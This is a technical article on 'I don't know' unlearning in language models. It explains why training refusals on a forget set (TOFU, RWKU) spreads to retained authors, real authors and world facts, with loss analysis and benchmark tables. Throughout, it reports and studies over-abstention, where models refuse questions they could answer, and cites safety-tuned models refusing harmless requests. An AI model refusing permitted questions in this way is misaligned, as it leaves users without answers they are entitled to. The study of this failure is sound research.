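# How training a language model to say "I don't know" about unlearned facts spreads to facts it should keep

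## What "I don't know" unlearning trains, and what counts as spread

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if part of its training data had never been there. With language models, the motive is usually privacy or copyright. A model learns facts about a private person or passages from a novel, and someone with a legal claim wants them removed. Retraining from scratch without the disputed text would work, but few developers would pay to do that for one request, and somebody would first have to find every document that mentions the person. Researchers therefore fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further on a small, chosen set of examples.

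Those examples come from a forget set, which holds the question-answer pairs whose content the model should stop revealing, and a retain set, which is used to preserve what the model should still answer. Ideally, the answers change only on the forget set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, turned this into a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned models on all the authors and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, with the remaining authors as the retain set. They remark that this is an odd goal for machine learning because "unlearning requires overfitting". The model has to behave differently for one author and the same for every other, while the training methods are designed to generalise. They were not surprised that unlearning biographies can spoil a model's answers about Barack Obama.

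The hard questions are those just outside the forget set. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 famous people, gives the example of Stephen King. A model that has unlearned him should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The neighbor set consists of questions like the one about Torrance, which are close to the forget set in subject, entity or form. In TOFU the retained authors also serve as neighbors, because the questions about them look just like the questions about the forgotten ones.

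### Suppressing an answer, or supplying another

The simplest way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update to make the true answer to each forget question less probable. It doesn't specify what the model should output instead. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call such objectives untargeted and those that specify a replacement response targeted.

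Untargeted unlearning can produce unreadable text. One model that Maini and colleagues trained to suppress its answers began a sentence about an author's career and then repeated the word "running". *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by weakening the training updates on examples the model has already unlearned. The resulting model wrote fluent sentences about the forgotten authors, but with the wrong facts.

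By the usual standard that is a success, because a model not trained on these authors would also make things up. When Yuan and colleagues tested a model trained only on the retained authors, GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about the missing authors to be hallucinations. But they argue that this is a poor goal when a real person has asked for removal. The person cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary errors, other people may believe it and pass it on, and correcting it may force the person to publish the facts they wanted removed.

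A refusal avoids those problems because it is readable and asserts nothing false about anyone. But Zhang and colleagues object that it falls short of the stricter standard, since a model that declines every question about an author is easy to distinguish from one that never learned about the author. A refusal also proves little about what remains in the weights. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses a control for this. It adds an instruction to each question to answer with exactly "I don't know" and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model keeps all its knowledge whatever it answers.

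Refusal targets also only work as answers to questions, so *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses them only on question-answer data such as TOFU. Jin and colleagues got around this limit by having the model itself write questions about each famous person, then replacing its answers with a refusal.

### The loss that trains the refusal

IDK fine-tuning, in the form that Maini and colleagues gave it, minimises a sum of two terms:

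$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R, w) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}}, w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $S_R$ for the retain set, and $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ for the forget set with every answer replaced by a refusal. The loss $L$ is the ordinary training loss, the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) given the question. For each forget question, the procedure picks one of 100 refusal templates and makes it more probable as the answer. For each retained question, it makes the correct answer more probable.

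The templates range from "I'm not sure." to "My databases don't cover that information." *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also uses a pool of 100 varied templates, to keep the model from overfitting to a single refusal pattern.

Neither term of this loss contains the true answer to a forget question, so that answer's probability may hardly change. The loss also doesn't directly penalise refusing a retained question, because neither term contains such a refusal.

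Unlearning also trains on fewer retained pairs than the formula suggests. Maini and colleagues wanted the computation required for unlearning to grow with the size of the forget set, so each pass through the forget set uses at most an equal number of retained pairs. Removing 10 authors involves 200 forget questions and up to 200 retained ones per pass. Five passes cover at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retained pairs. When the model refuses a retained question, it will therefore often be one that the unlearning run never used.

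Maini and colleagues call this method "preference optimization", which is a little misleading. They had tried the real thing, direct preference optimization (DPO), and found it unstable and hard to optimise. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues did run it on TOFU, with a refusal as the preferred response $y_w$ and the true answer as the rejected response $y_l$:

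$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction compares the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the model before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely and when the true answer becomes less likely, so the DPO variant explicitly trains the model away from the true answer, which IDK fine-tuning does not do. The DPO variant has no term for retained facts, and researchers usually add one, either the loss on correct answers or a penalty for drifting from the original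 model's predictions on the retain set.

Papers in this literature use the same abbreviations for different things. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, "RT" means the retain term, which guards against spread. Their "IDK+RT" is the two-part loss above, which Yuan and colleagues mostly write as "IDK+GD". In Jin and colleagues' paper, "RT" means rejection tuning, the refusal training that causes spread. It trains on refusals alone, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that it uses no retain set during training. The meaning of "DPO" also varies. Jin and colleagues use fabricated descriptions of the person as the preferred response, so their DPO results do not bear on refusal.

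### One question, five outputs

Spread occurs when a model trained to refuse the questions in the forget set also refuses other questions. Some spread is desirable, because unlearning has failed if the model refuses a forget question but answers a rephrased version of it. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) scores desirable and undesirable spread separately. Its "generalization" score is the share of questions about a concept's subtypes that the model refuses. Its "specificity" score is the share of questions about the concept's siblings and parents that the model does not refuse, so spread to those concepts lowers it.

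The harm from this training is over-abstention, where the model refuses a question that it should answer and could answer before unlearning. (Yuan and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, call this "excessive ignorance".) Several other failures resemble it. TOFU includes the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?", with the reference answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The table lists five outputs a model might give if she were one of the retained authors, with the ROUGE recall that each would score by a simple word count.

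| What has happened | Output | ROUGE recall | Answer probability | Counts as a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-abstention | "I'm not sure." | 0 | can stay high | yes |
| Lost knowledge | "Carmen Montenegro is a writer." | 0.2 | low | no |
| Garbled output | the reference answer, then "work work work work" | 1.0 | varies | no |
| Fabricated answer | "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance." | 0.8 | varies | no |
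| Proper abstention, by a model that never learned about her | "I'm not sure." | 0 | low | yes |

A model gives the same "I don't know" response whether it is abstaining properly or over-abstaining. Only the model's history distinguishes the two, so an experiment has to establish what the model could answer before unlearning. Jin and colleagues asked LLaMA3 8B their candidate questions and kept only those it answered correctly. Maini and colleagues first taught their models the facts.

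A refusal can also hide lost knowledge. A model that says "I'm not sure." about Montenegro may still know the answer or may have lost it during unlearning. Both cases count as over-abstention because the model could answer before, but the remedies would differ, since a model that still knows the answer only needs to stop refusing.

### What each measure picks up

ROUGE recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's output. It drops to about zero when the model refuses, so it is sensitive to over-abstention, but it is a crude measure of most other things. The fabricated answer in the table scores 0.8 because it gets eight of the ten reference words right. Garbled text after a correct answer doesn't lower the score, so Yuan and colleagues added separate measures for repetition, similarity to the model's earlier output, and factual agreement with the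 reference. A model that guesses in full sentences without knowing the answer also scores well above one that refuses. Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on TOFU questions before it had learned anything about the invented authors, and 0.985 afterwards.

Answer probability is measured differently. The evaluator feeds the reference answer to the model token by token, records the probability the model gives each token, and corrects for length. Because the evaluator supplies the answer, the figure can stay high even when the model refuses every question. Suppose the model used to give each token of a ten-token answer a probability near 1, and refusal training cuts the first token's probability to 0.01 because the model now usually starts a refusal there. The model refuses when it generates its own answer, but the other nine tokens still have probabilities near 1 once the evaluator has supplied the first.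 Under Maini and colleagues' definition, which here is the tenth root of the product, the answer probability is 0.63. Yuan and colleagues write the measure as a plain average over tokens, which gives 0.90. In their TOFU runs, IDK fine-tuning had little effect on the probability of the original answers, while ROUGE on the retain set fell almost in step with ROUGE on the forget set.

A high answer probability with a ROUGE recall near zero thus suggests that the model still has the knowledge but refuses to give it. This evidence is indirect. The refusal rate, the share of a set of questions that the model declines, measures refusal directly, but its meaning depends on which questions are in the set. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, warns that an abstention rate over all questions mixes false refusals with appropriate ones, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily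 mean better behaviour. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two separately and defines an over-abstention rate as the fraction of answerable questions on which the model abstains. For unlearning, "answerable" has to mean retained or neighbor questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning.

Refusal rates depend on detectors, which make mistakes. The one in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know", single words such as "unknown", and a "No" at the start of a sentence. Judged against GPT-4.1-mini's labels on 4,000 responses, 87.6% of the responses it flagged were refusals, it caught 90.6% of all refusals, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. That is accurate enough to show a collapse into refusal but less reliable for small amounts of spread, since a measured rate of 2% or 3% on retained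 questions could be entirely detector error. It would also count a correct "No" to a yes-or-no question as a refusal. Phrase matching did worse in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, with false positives of 13.1% on 934 hand-labelled responses, which a rule based on response length cut to 8.8%. Refusal detectors also don't detect fabricated or forgotten answers.

Many papers report none of these figures on their own and give model utility instead. TOFU defines model utility as the harmonic mean of nine numbers: ROUGE recall, answer probability and a "truth ratio" score, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The truth ratio compares the average probability of several wrong answers with the probability of a paraphrased right answer. The evaluator supplies all of these answers, so a model can start refusing questions with almost no change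 in its truth ratio.

A harmonic mean divides the count of numbers by the sum of their reciprocals, so the smallest number dominates, and the mean falls to zero when any component does. With eight components at 0.9 and one at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a single bad score would noticeably lower the result. But a model utility near zero does not show what went wrong. A model that has lost no facts but refuses every question about the retained authors can score as badly as one that prints gibberish. Yuan and colleagues include their three extra measures in model utility, so their figures are not on the same scale as those of Maini and colleagues.

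## Analysis of the loss: why rewarding right answers does not block refusals

The IDK fine-tuning loss rewards correct answers on the retain set, but the resulting model still refuses retained questions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the forget and retain sets. In TOFU, questions in both sets ask for the same things, such as an author's genre or parents' jobs, and differ mainly in the name. IDK fine-tuning raises the probability of refusing forget questions, and because retained questions are almost the same input to the model, it also raises the probability of refusing those.

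On this account, the usual retain losses directly counter a side effect of gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of right answers on the forget set and, with it, on the retain set. Refusal training hardly changes the probability of right answers but raises the probability of the refusal, which a retain loss doesn't target. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose the answer preservation loss, which targets the refusal's probability.

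The step from forget questions to retained ones is the one they hedge, writing that refusal training "may also lead to" the increase. A standard first-order approximation makes it concrete. Suppose training takes one small gradient step, of size $\eta$, that makes a refusal $r$ more likely for a forget question $x_F$. The log probability of the same refusal for a retained question $x_R$ then changes by about

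$$\Delta \log p(r|x_R) \approx \eta\, \nabla_w \log p(r|x_F) \cdot \nabla_w \log p(r|x_R)$$

Each gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights $w$ to make the refusal more likely for that question. If the two questions produce similar activations, their gradients should point in similar directions. The dot product of the gradients is then positive, and the refusal becomes more likely for both questions.

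*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) provides some evidence that refusals spread between similar internal states. It studies models trained to refuse questions they would otherwise get wrong, and separates wrong answers that draw on what the model associates with the subject from those unconnected to any such knowledge. The unconnected answers produce hidden states (the model's internal representations of the input) that resemble one another, and refusal training on them generalised. Hidden states for answers that draw on associations vary from subject to subject, and a model trained to refuse those refused only 33% of the test examples of the same kind.

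### Right answers and refusals compete for the same probability

Retain losses do, however, make refusals less likely on the questions they train on. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if the right answer's first token has a probability of 0.97, all refusal openings together have at most 0.03. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss on correct answers, therefore lowers the probability of competing tokens as it raises that of the right one. The gradient on a wrong token's score equals that token's current probability, so more probable wrong tokens are pushed down harder. If "I" had a probability of 0.9 as the first token of an answer about a retained author, a training step on that question would lower its score sharply.

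KL divergence, the other common retain loss, constrains refusals more explicitly because it compares the unlearned model's whole next-token distribution with the original model's, including the probabilities of tokens that open refusals. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each loss protects retained data using dot products of gradients, much as in the formula above, and found that KL protected it more than cross-entropy did. However, the paper tested this with negative preference optimization, and its measure tracks the loss on right answers, so the result doesn't directly show how well KL prevents refusals.

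Yuan and colleagues combined KL with the DPO form of refusal training, and the model still collapsed. After it unlearned 10 authors, its ROUGE recall on the retain set was 0.002. KL constrains refusal tokens, so the lack of such a constraint can't be the whole explanation for the collapse.

A result from Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they paired the IDK objective with KL to remove the same number of authors from Llama-2-7B, model utility rose from 0.635 to 0.647. The model cannot have been refusing most retained questions, or its utility would have collapsed. But it may not have learned to refuse the forget questions either. The reported scores measure remaining knowledge and overall utility, not refusals, and the forget-set answers were about as recoverable as before. Wang and colleagues also tuned their settings separately, so the two experiments differ in more than the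 form of the refusal loss.

### The first token of a long answer

Cross-entropy and KL both penalize refusals on retained questions, but averaging the loss over an answer's tokens may be one reason the penalty is too weak to prevent them. The first token largely decides whether the model answers or refuses, but in a 20-token answer it gets only one twentieth of the weight.

Like the earlier ten-token example, this one uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose every token in a retained answer starts with a probability of 0.97. Refusal training then lowers the first token's probability to 0.005 and leaves the others unchanged.

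| Answer length | First token's weight | Average loss | Answer probability (geometric mean) | Plain average over tokens | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 20% | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.4% |
| 20 tokens | 5% | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.3% |
| 40 tokens | 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.2% |

The 20-token answer still has a length-normalised probability of about 0.75, even though the other possible first tokens now share a probability of 0.995. If most of that share is on "I", the output begins with "I" under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable next token. The model then refuses, because IDK fine-tuning has also made "'m not sure" a likely continuation. Its chance of producing the full reference answer by random sampling has dropped from 54% to 0.3%.

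Refusal training leaves the right answer's length-normalised probability almost unchanged, and this is the figure researchers usually report. But the probability of the whole answer can still fall to almost nothing.

Averaging doesn't completely hide the damage. In the 20-token example, the first token accounts for about 90% of the remaining loss, so further training on that question would mostly repair the opening. But the formula suggests that the repair comes late. The push on the correct token's score is its weight in the average multiplied by one minus its probability. For the retained answer's first token, the push starts at 0.03 divided by 20, or 0.0015. For a forget question with a five-token refusal that the model almost never gives yet, it is about 1 divided by 5, or 0.2, which is more than 100 times as large. The push to restore the retained answer reaches 0.05 only after the probability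 of its first token has fallen to 0.005. By then the refusal may be well established on the forget set, and the push behind it will have shrunk.

This account of the timing is inferred from the loss and ignores how the two pushes interact through shared weights. But it fits what Maini and colleagues saw with their refusal objective, where model utility dropped drastically at first and then gradually recovered, while the quality of the forgetting declined. They attributed this pattern to an unstable balance between the two losses during training.

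Research on safety training partly supports the idea that a response's opening matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on the same harmful requests with differently arranged responses, then tested them on harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in one benchmark when the training responses began with a stock refusal sentence, 60% when they ended with it, and 71% when they gave only the reasons for refusing. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below in all three cases. IDK fine-tuning always puts the refusal first, the arrangement that did worst here.

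However, the same experiment is evidence against part of the averaging account. If a short refusal does more harm because its first token gets a larger share of the loss, training on the refusal sentence alone should cause more false refusals than training on the sentence plus an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite, answering 48% of the harmless questions after the short version and 39% after the long one. Mistral-7B gave mixed results. Unless the experiment averaged the loss differently, the length of the refusal matters less than the arithmetic implies.

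Some retain losses give the first answer token even less weight. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), the retain loss covers every token of the retained example, while the forget loss covers only the response. If the retain loss is averaged over tokens, including a 15-token question before a 20-token answer would cut the first answer token's weight from 5% to under 3%.

### Questions that get no protection

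The argument so far applies to retained questions that appear in training. Unlearning samples so few retained questions that most are protected only if training on the sampled ones also protects the rest.

That protection probably spreads less well than refusal, though this is again an inference. The same refusal is a valid training target for every forget question, so all of those examples push the model towards the same small group of responses. A correct answer fits only one question, so learning to begin one answer with "Carmen" does little to protect the answer to a question about someone else, beyond reinforcing the general habit of answering.

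Low coverage alone explains little, however. Removing two authors involves at most 200 draws from 3,960 retained pairs, or 5%, which is lower coverage than when removing 10 authors. Yet in the runs by Yuan and colleagues, model utility after IDK fine-tuning was 0.67 with two authors removed and zero with 10. The two-author task trains on only a fifth as many refusals, and that seems to have mattered more.

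Questions outside the retain set, such as those about real authors in TOFU, have no term in the loss, so the model's answers to them depend on how the trained examples generalise. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) shows how a narrow retain set can conceal lost answers to such questions. Its experiment removed knowledge of the Challenger disaster, using a retain set of questions related in meaning. Every method seemed to work well when tested on the same kind of questions. A finer test found large losses on closely related questions, and under most methods the losses were disproportionately large on questions that merely contained the word "Challenger". Adding such questions to the training data improved both forgetting and retention for all methods but one. The comparison measured lost answers in general, so the losses may not all have been refusals.

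The form of the prompt can also fall outside the training data. In *SEPS* (2025), models learned to answer retained questions correctly and to refuse forget questions, with only one question in each prompt. When a prompt contained two retained questions, the models struggled to answer the second and often refused it. When a prompt contained two forget questions, they revealed the forgotten answer to the first more often than when that question appeared alone.

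A model can also keep its answers to questions similar to the forgotten ones when training covers them. The model in *Unlearning That Lasts* was trained to answer "No idea" about the forgotten topics, but on retained questions close to those topics and on paraphrases of those questions, only 4.2% of its outputs were refusals or repeated refusal words.

### Evidence from teaching models to abstain

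Research on refusal-aware instruction tuning has studied the same conflict. This method teaches a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. The trainer asks the model each training question, keeps the original answer if the model gets it right, and replaces it with "I don't know" if not. This training also causes over-abstention. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite a fall in accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%.

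They trace it to two conflicts in the training data. The first, "static conflict", closely resembles the argument about TOFU. Two questions with nearly identical hidden states get opposite targets, one an answer and the other a refusal. They measured the share of refusal examples that had at least one answered example with a cosine similarity above a threshold (1 means the hidden states point in exactly the same direction). Even at 0.97, the share was substantial across several models and datasets. The second, "dynamic conflict", arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. After a trial round of fine-tuning, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's correctness improved on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong, but their target was still "I don't know".

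CRaFT drops refusal examples that the model is on the way to learning. It also selects examples by certainty, keeping the answers the model was surest of and the refusals where it was least sure. This selection reduced the number of pairs of similar examples with opposite targets, so it comes close to a direct test of the similarity argument.

On TriviaQA, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered 66.8% of questions correctly before training and 45.4% after the standard method. Selection by certainty alone raised this to 49.1% but also produced more wrong answers. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the same change lowered correct answers from 63.9% to 57.5%. The full CRaFT method gave fewer correct answers than the standard method on both benchmarks, 43.5% on TriviaQA and 53.3% on MMLU. It also gave fewer wrong answers, so it refused more often. Zhu and colleagues count CRaFT as the better method because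 they use a score that rewards avoided errors, but by the definition of over-abstention used for unlearning, it made over-abstention worse in these two tests. The training data for all these refusal-trained models also contained four refusals for every answered example, which could cause over-abstention without any conflict between similar questions.

The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared models trained to refuse harmful requests before unknown questions with models trained in the reverse order. Training on harmful requests first substantially reduced general capability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved them. Unlearning often starts from a chat model that has already had safety training, so it may follow the more damaging order.

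The analogy with unlearning holds for the basic mechanism, in which a shared set of weights has to produce opposite responses to similar inputs. It fails on how the model can tell those inputs apart. A model that lacks an answer tends to be less certain, and training can attach the refusal to that uncertainty. In TOFU, the model has learned the forgotten and retained authors equally well, so its certainty does little to distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues' remedy doesn't transfer easily either. They could discard refusal examples that were too close to answered ones, but in unlearning those examples are part of what someone has asked to have removed.

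A reliable cue in the input would help, and training can tie refusal to such a cue very tightly. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without that instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, so the refusal had not spread at all, even where it was wanted. An author's name is also a cue, and in principle a perfect one. But the instruction explicitly asked for refusal, while an unlearning run has to attach refusal to 10 or 20 particular names and no others, in questions that are otherwise almost identical.

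## Controlled experiments on invented authors

TOFU makes spread easy to measure because its facts are invented and the experimenters know when the model learned them. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies. They gave it each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs, along with words from real book titles as raw material, and asked for 20 question-answer pairs per author, with the author's full name in every question.

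They settled on this recipe after a trial run of 50 authors, made with a looser prompt, proved too uniform. Most of those authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and had a university education, and most of their book titles used words like "echoes", "shadows" or "tides". Variety affects how far refusals spread, because a model can only limit its refusals to certain authors if it can tell them from the rest. It can usually do this by name, but one forget question that Yuan and colleagues print asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date, so the model has to recognise the birthplace and the date.

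The forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, or 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the data. After unlearning, the model faces three test sets at growing distance from the forgotten authors:

- **Retained authors**, the other invented ones. A typical question is "How many novels has Yevgeny Grimkov published?"
- **Real authors**, whom the model knows from its original training.
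- **World facts**, such as "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?"

The reference answers for real authors and world facts are very short, often a single word, so ROUGE recall on them is close to a yes-or-no score. Answer probability is also calculated differently for these questions, as the correct answer's share of the combined probability of several possible answers.

### What invented authors control for, and what they leave out

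Nobody knows how often the training data mentioned a real person, but in TOFU the model sees every invented author the same number of times. Forgotten and retained authors differ only in which list the experimenter put them on, so if the model refuses a question about a retained author, the reason can't be that it never learned the answer. The experimenter can also fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on only the retained authors for comparison.

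This control makes the experiments less realistic. The model learns about the invented authors in one short round of fine-tuning on questions and answers, and unlearning and testing use the same format, whereas a model learns about real people from articles, lists and passing mentions in its original training data. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation "by design". They also supply a complete retain set, and they expect that finding a suitable one will be a challenge in practice.

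TOFU has two other limits as a test of spread. First, its test sets differ in more than subject. The model learned about Grimkov recently and answers questions about him in full sentences, but it learned where the Eiffel Tower is long ago, and the reference answer to that question is one word. If the model refuses the Grimkov question more often, any of these differences could be the reason. Second, every test item is a question, so TOFU can't show whether a model that refuses to say where the Eiffel Tower is would also refuse to summarise a letter.

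### The 2024 baselines

Maini and colleagues tested refusal training alongside three methods based on gradient ascent, using Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. They judged each method by model utility and by "forget quality", the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of a model trained only on the retained authors. A value above 0.05 means the test does not reliably distinguish the two models. Forget quality is a poor measure of refusal training because a model can start refusing with little change in its truth ratios.

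When the forget set was 1 per cent of the data, utility stayed high, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With larger forget sets, every method lost a lot of utility. On a plot of forget quality against utility, refusal training followed the zig-zag path of collapse and partial recovery described earlier. Gradient ascent with a retain loss also zig-zagged, but gradient ascent alone did not, which fits the explanation that the two loss terms were working against each other. Because of the zig-zag, a model scored after five passes through the forget set may still be collapsing or may already be recovering.

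Zhang and colleagues included IDK fine-tuning as a baseline in their paper on negative preference optimization. They ran it and several DPO variants on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes instead of five and averaged the scores over five random seeds. The models trained to refuse tended to answer even commonsense questions with "I don't know" or something similar. Zhang and colleagues thought this might be acceptable if the only aim was to block undesirable content, but not under their stricter standard. With 20 authors removed, none of the refusal baselines reached a forget quality of 0.05.

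### Refusals by forget-set size and distance

Yuan and colleagues reported the damage separately for each test set and measure. They started from the Llama-2-7B-chat model that Maini and colleagues had fine-tuned on all 200 authors and released, and unlearned for five passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives their results for IDK fine-tuning and for the DPO variant, both of which used the ordinary loss on correct answers as the retain loss. All columns but the last show ROUGE recall.

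| Method | Authors removed | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts | Answer probability, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK fine-tuning | 2 | 0.010 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.74 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 20 | 0.011 | 0.14 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.83 |
| DPO variant | 2 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
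| DPO variant | 10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DPO variant | 20 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

When two authors are removed, IDK fine-tuning does more harm to knowledge that is closer to the forgotten authors. The model refuses almost all questions about those authors and loses about half its ROUGE on the other invented authors. On real authors and world facts, it does nearly as well as the DPO model, which had changed little with so few authors removed and still revealed part of the forgotten answers. The entailment score, for which a separate language model judges whether an answer agrees with the reference, shows the same pattern. On retained authors, 52% of the IDK model's answers passed, against 95% for the DPO model.

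With ten authors removed, the IDK model no longer distinguishes forgotten authors from retained ones. ROUGE is 0.014 on forgotten authors, 0.013 on retained authors, and zero on world facts, the set farthest from the forgotten authors. Only 1 in 300 answers about retained authors passed the entailment check, and none did on the other two test sets.

The scores suggest that the model still has most of this knowledge. It gives retained answers a probability of 0.74. On world facts, the right answer's share of the probability is 0.435, close to the 0.446 of the model that had unlearned two authors and still answered these questions. The output is also readable. Yuan and colleagues measure repetition with "token entropy", which is near 1 when few words repeat, and the IDK model scores 0.95 on retained questions. The IDK model had mostly learned to decline. One of their gradient-ascent models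 also ended with a utility of zero, but it had lost the ability to produce coherent text, and its answer probability and token entropy on retained authors were zero too.

The retain loss also failed on questions it had covered. If training could draw the test questions about retained authors like any others, roughly a quarter of them were training examples, with the right answer as the target. The model still failed on almost all the test questions about those authors.

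With 20 authors removed, the model partly recovers, and the order by distance reverses. Retained authors, the test set most like the forgotten ones, now have the highest ROUGE at 0.14, against 0.015 for real authors and 0.029 for world facts. This is probably because the retain loss covers only the invented authors. ROUGE on the forgotten authors stays at 0.011, so the model has begun to separate retained from forgotten authors again.

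Model utility barely reflects this recovery, rising from zero with 10 authors removed to 0.058 with 20. It is a harmonic mean of 18 scores, and in the 10-author run three of them are exactly zero, which makes the whole mean zero. Those three scores only had to reach about 0.01 to 0.03 for the mean to rise to 0.058.

### Does the question format carry the refusal?

A question about the Eiffel Tower and one about an invented author's parents have little in common, except that both are short factual questions put to a chat model. If training on the second makes the model refuse the first, the model has probably learned to associate refusing with something that general. The change with forget-set size fits this explanation. The 40 questions about two authors share two names and two sets of biographical details, while the 200 questions about ten authors, with different birthplaces and genres,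 share little beyond their form, which makes the form the easiest thing for the model to associate with refusing. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied the format while keeping the subject fixed.

Gradient ascent did more damage close to the forgotten subject than far from it, whereas IDK fine-tuning on ten authors removed answers at every distance. When Yuan and colleagues used gradient ascent with the same retain loss to remove ten authors, ROUGE fell to 0.03 on retained authors and zero on real ones, but stayed at 0.41 on world facts. Some of the answers about world facts were correct at first and then trailed off into repeated words. Maini and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in the same order, with retained authors suffering most, real authors less and world facts hardly at all.

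The DPO variant also made the model refuse nearly all questions about retained and real authors, but with ten authors removed it still answered about a quarter of the world-fact questions. The subject of a question therefore seems to have kept some influence on whether the model refused. That influence also depended on the retain loss. When Yuan and colleagues used KL divergence as the retain loss instead and removed 20 authors, ROUGE on world facts was zero.

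The test sets also leave open the possibility that training made refusal openings more likely after any prompt, not just after factual questions. Only test items in other forms, such as requests for a poem or a translation, could distinguish these two possibilities, and TOFU has none.

### More authors, or more training?

Larger forget sets also mean longer training. Yuan and colleagues fixed the number of passes at five and the batch size at 32. If each batch contains 32 forget questions, removing 2 authors takes about 6 weight updates, removing 10 takes about 31, and removing 20 takes about 62. The collapse between 2 and 10 authors could therefore come from the fivefold increase in updates rather than the additional authors.

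The 20-author run had twice as many updates as the 10-author run and did slightly better, so damage doesn't simply grow with the number of updates. This result fits the zig-zag path, in which 6 updates would be too few for the full collapse, 31 would leave the model at its lowest point, and 62 would be enough for the retain loss to repair some of the damage. The longer run was also trained on about twice as many retained examples.

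The number of updates can't be the whole cause either, because Yuan and colleagues kept the same training schedule and avoided the collapse by replacing the retain loss with their answer preservation loss. A direct test would train on 2 authors for 31 updates, or on 20 authors for 6 updates. Maini and colleagues extended training on the 1 per cent forget set to ten passes, but that is only about 12 updates, and they were testing whether forget quality would improve.

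The collapse may also depend partly on the learning rate. Maini and colleagues tried 0.00001, 0.000001 and 0.0000005, and found that 0.000001 was already too small to change the weights appreciably. Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues kept to 0.00001 in their main TOFU runs, so all three groups shared this setting. The results of Yuan and colleagues are also less certain than reporting them to three decimal places makes them look, because the paper gives a single number for each condition with no spread over random seeds.

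### Low-rank adapters

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, which limits how much the model can change. They used matrices of rank 8, kept the five passes, and tried four learning rates for each method, reporting the one that best balanced utility and forgetting.

"Forget efficacy" measures forgetting as one minus the average of five scores on the forget set: ROUGE, answer probability, truth ratio, similarity to the model's earlier output, and entailment. A higher value means the model reveals less of the material it was meant to forget. A model that refused every forget question would score near zero on three of the five, so its efficacy would be at least about 0.6 even if the other two scores were at their maximum.

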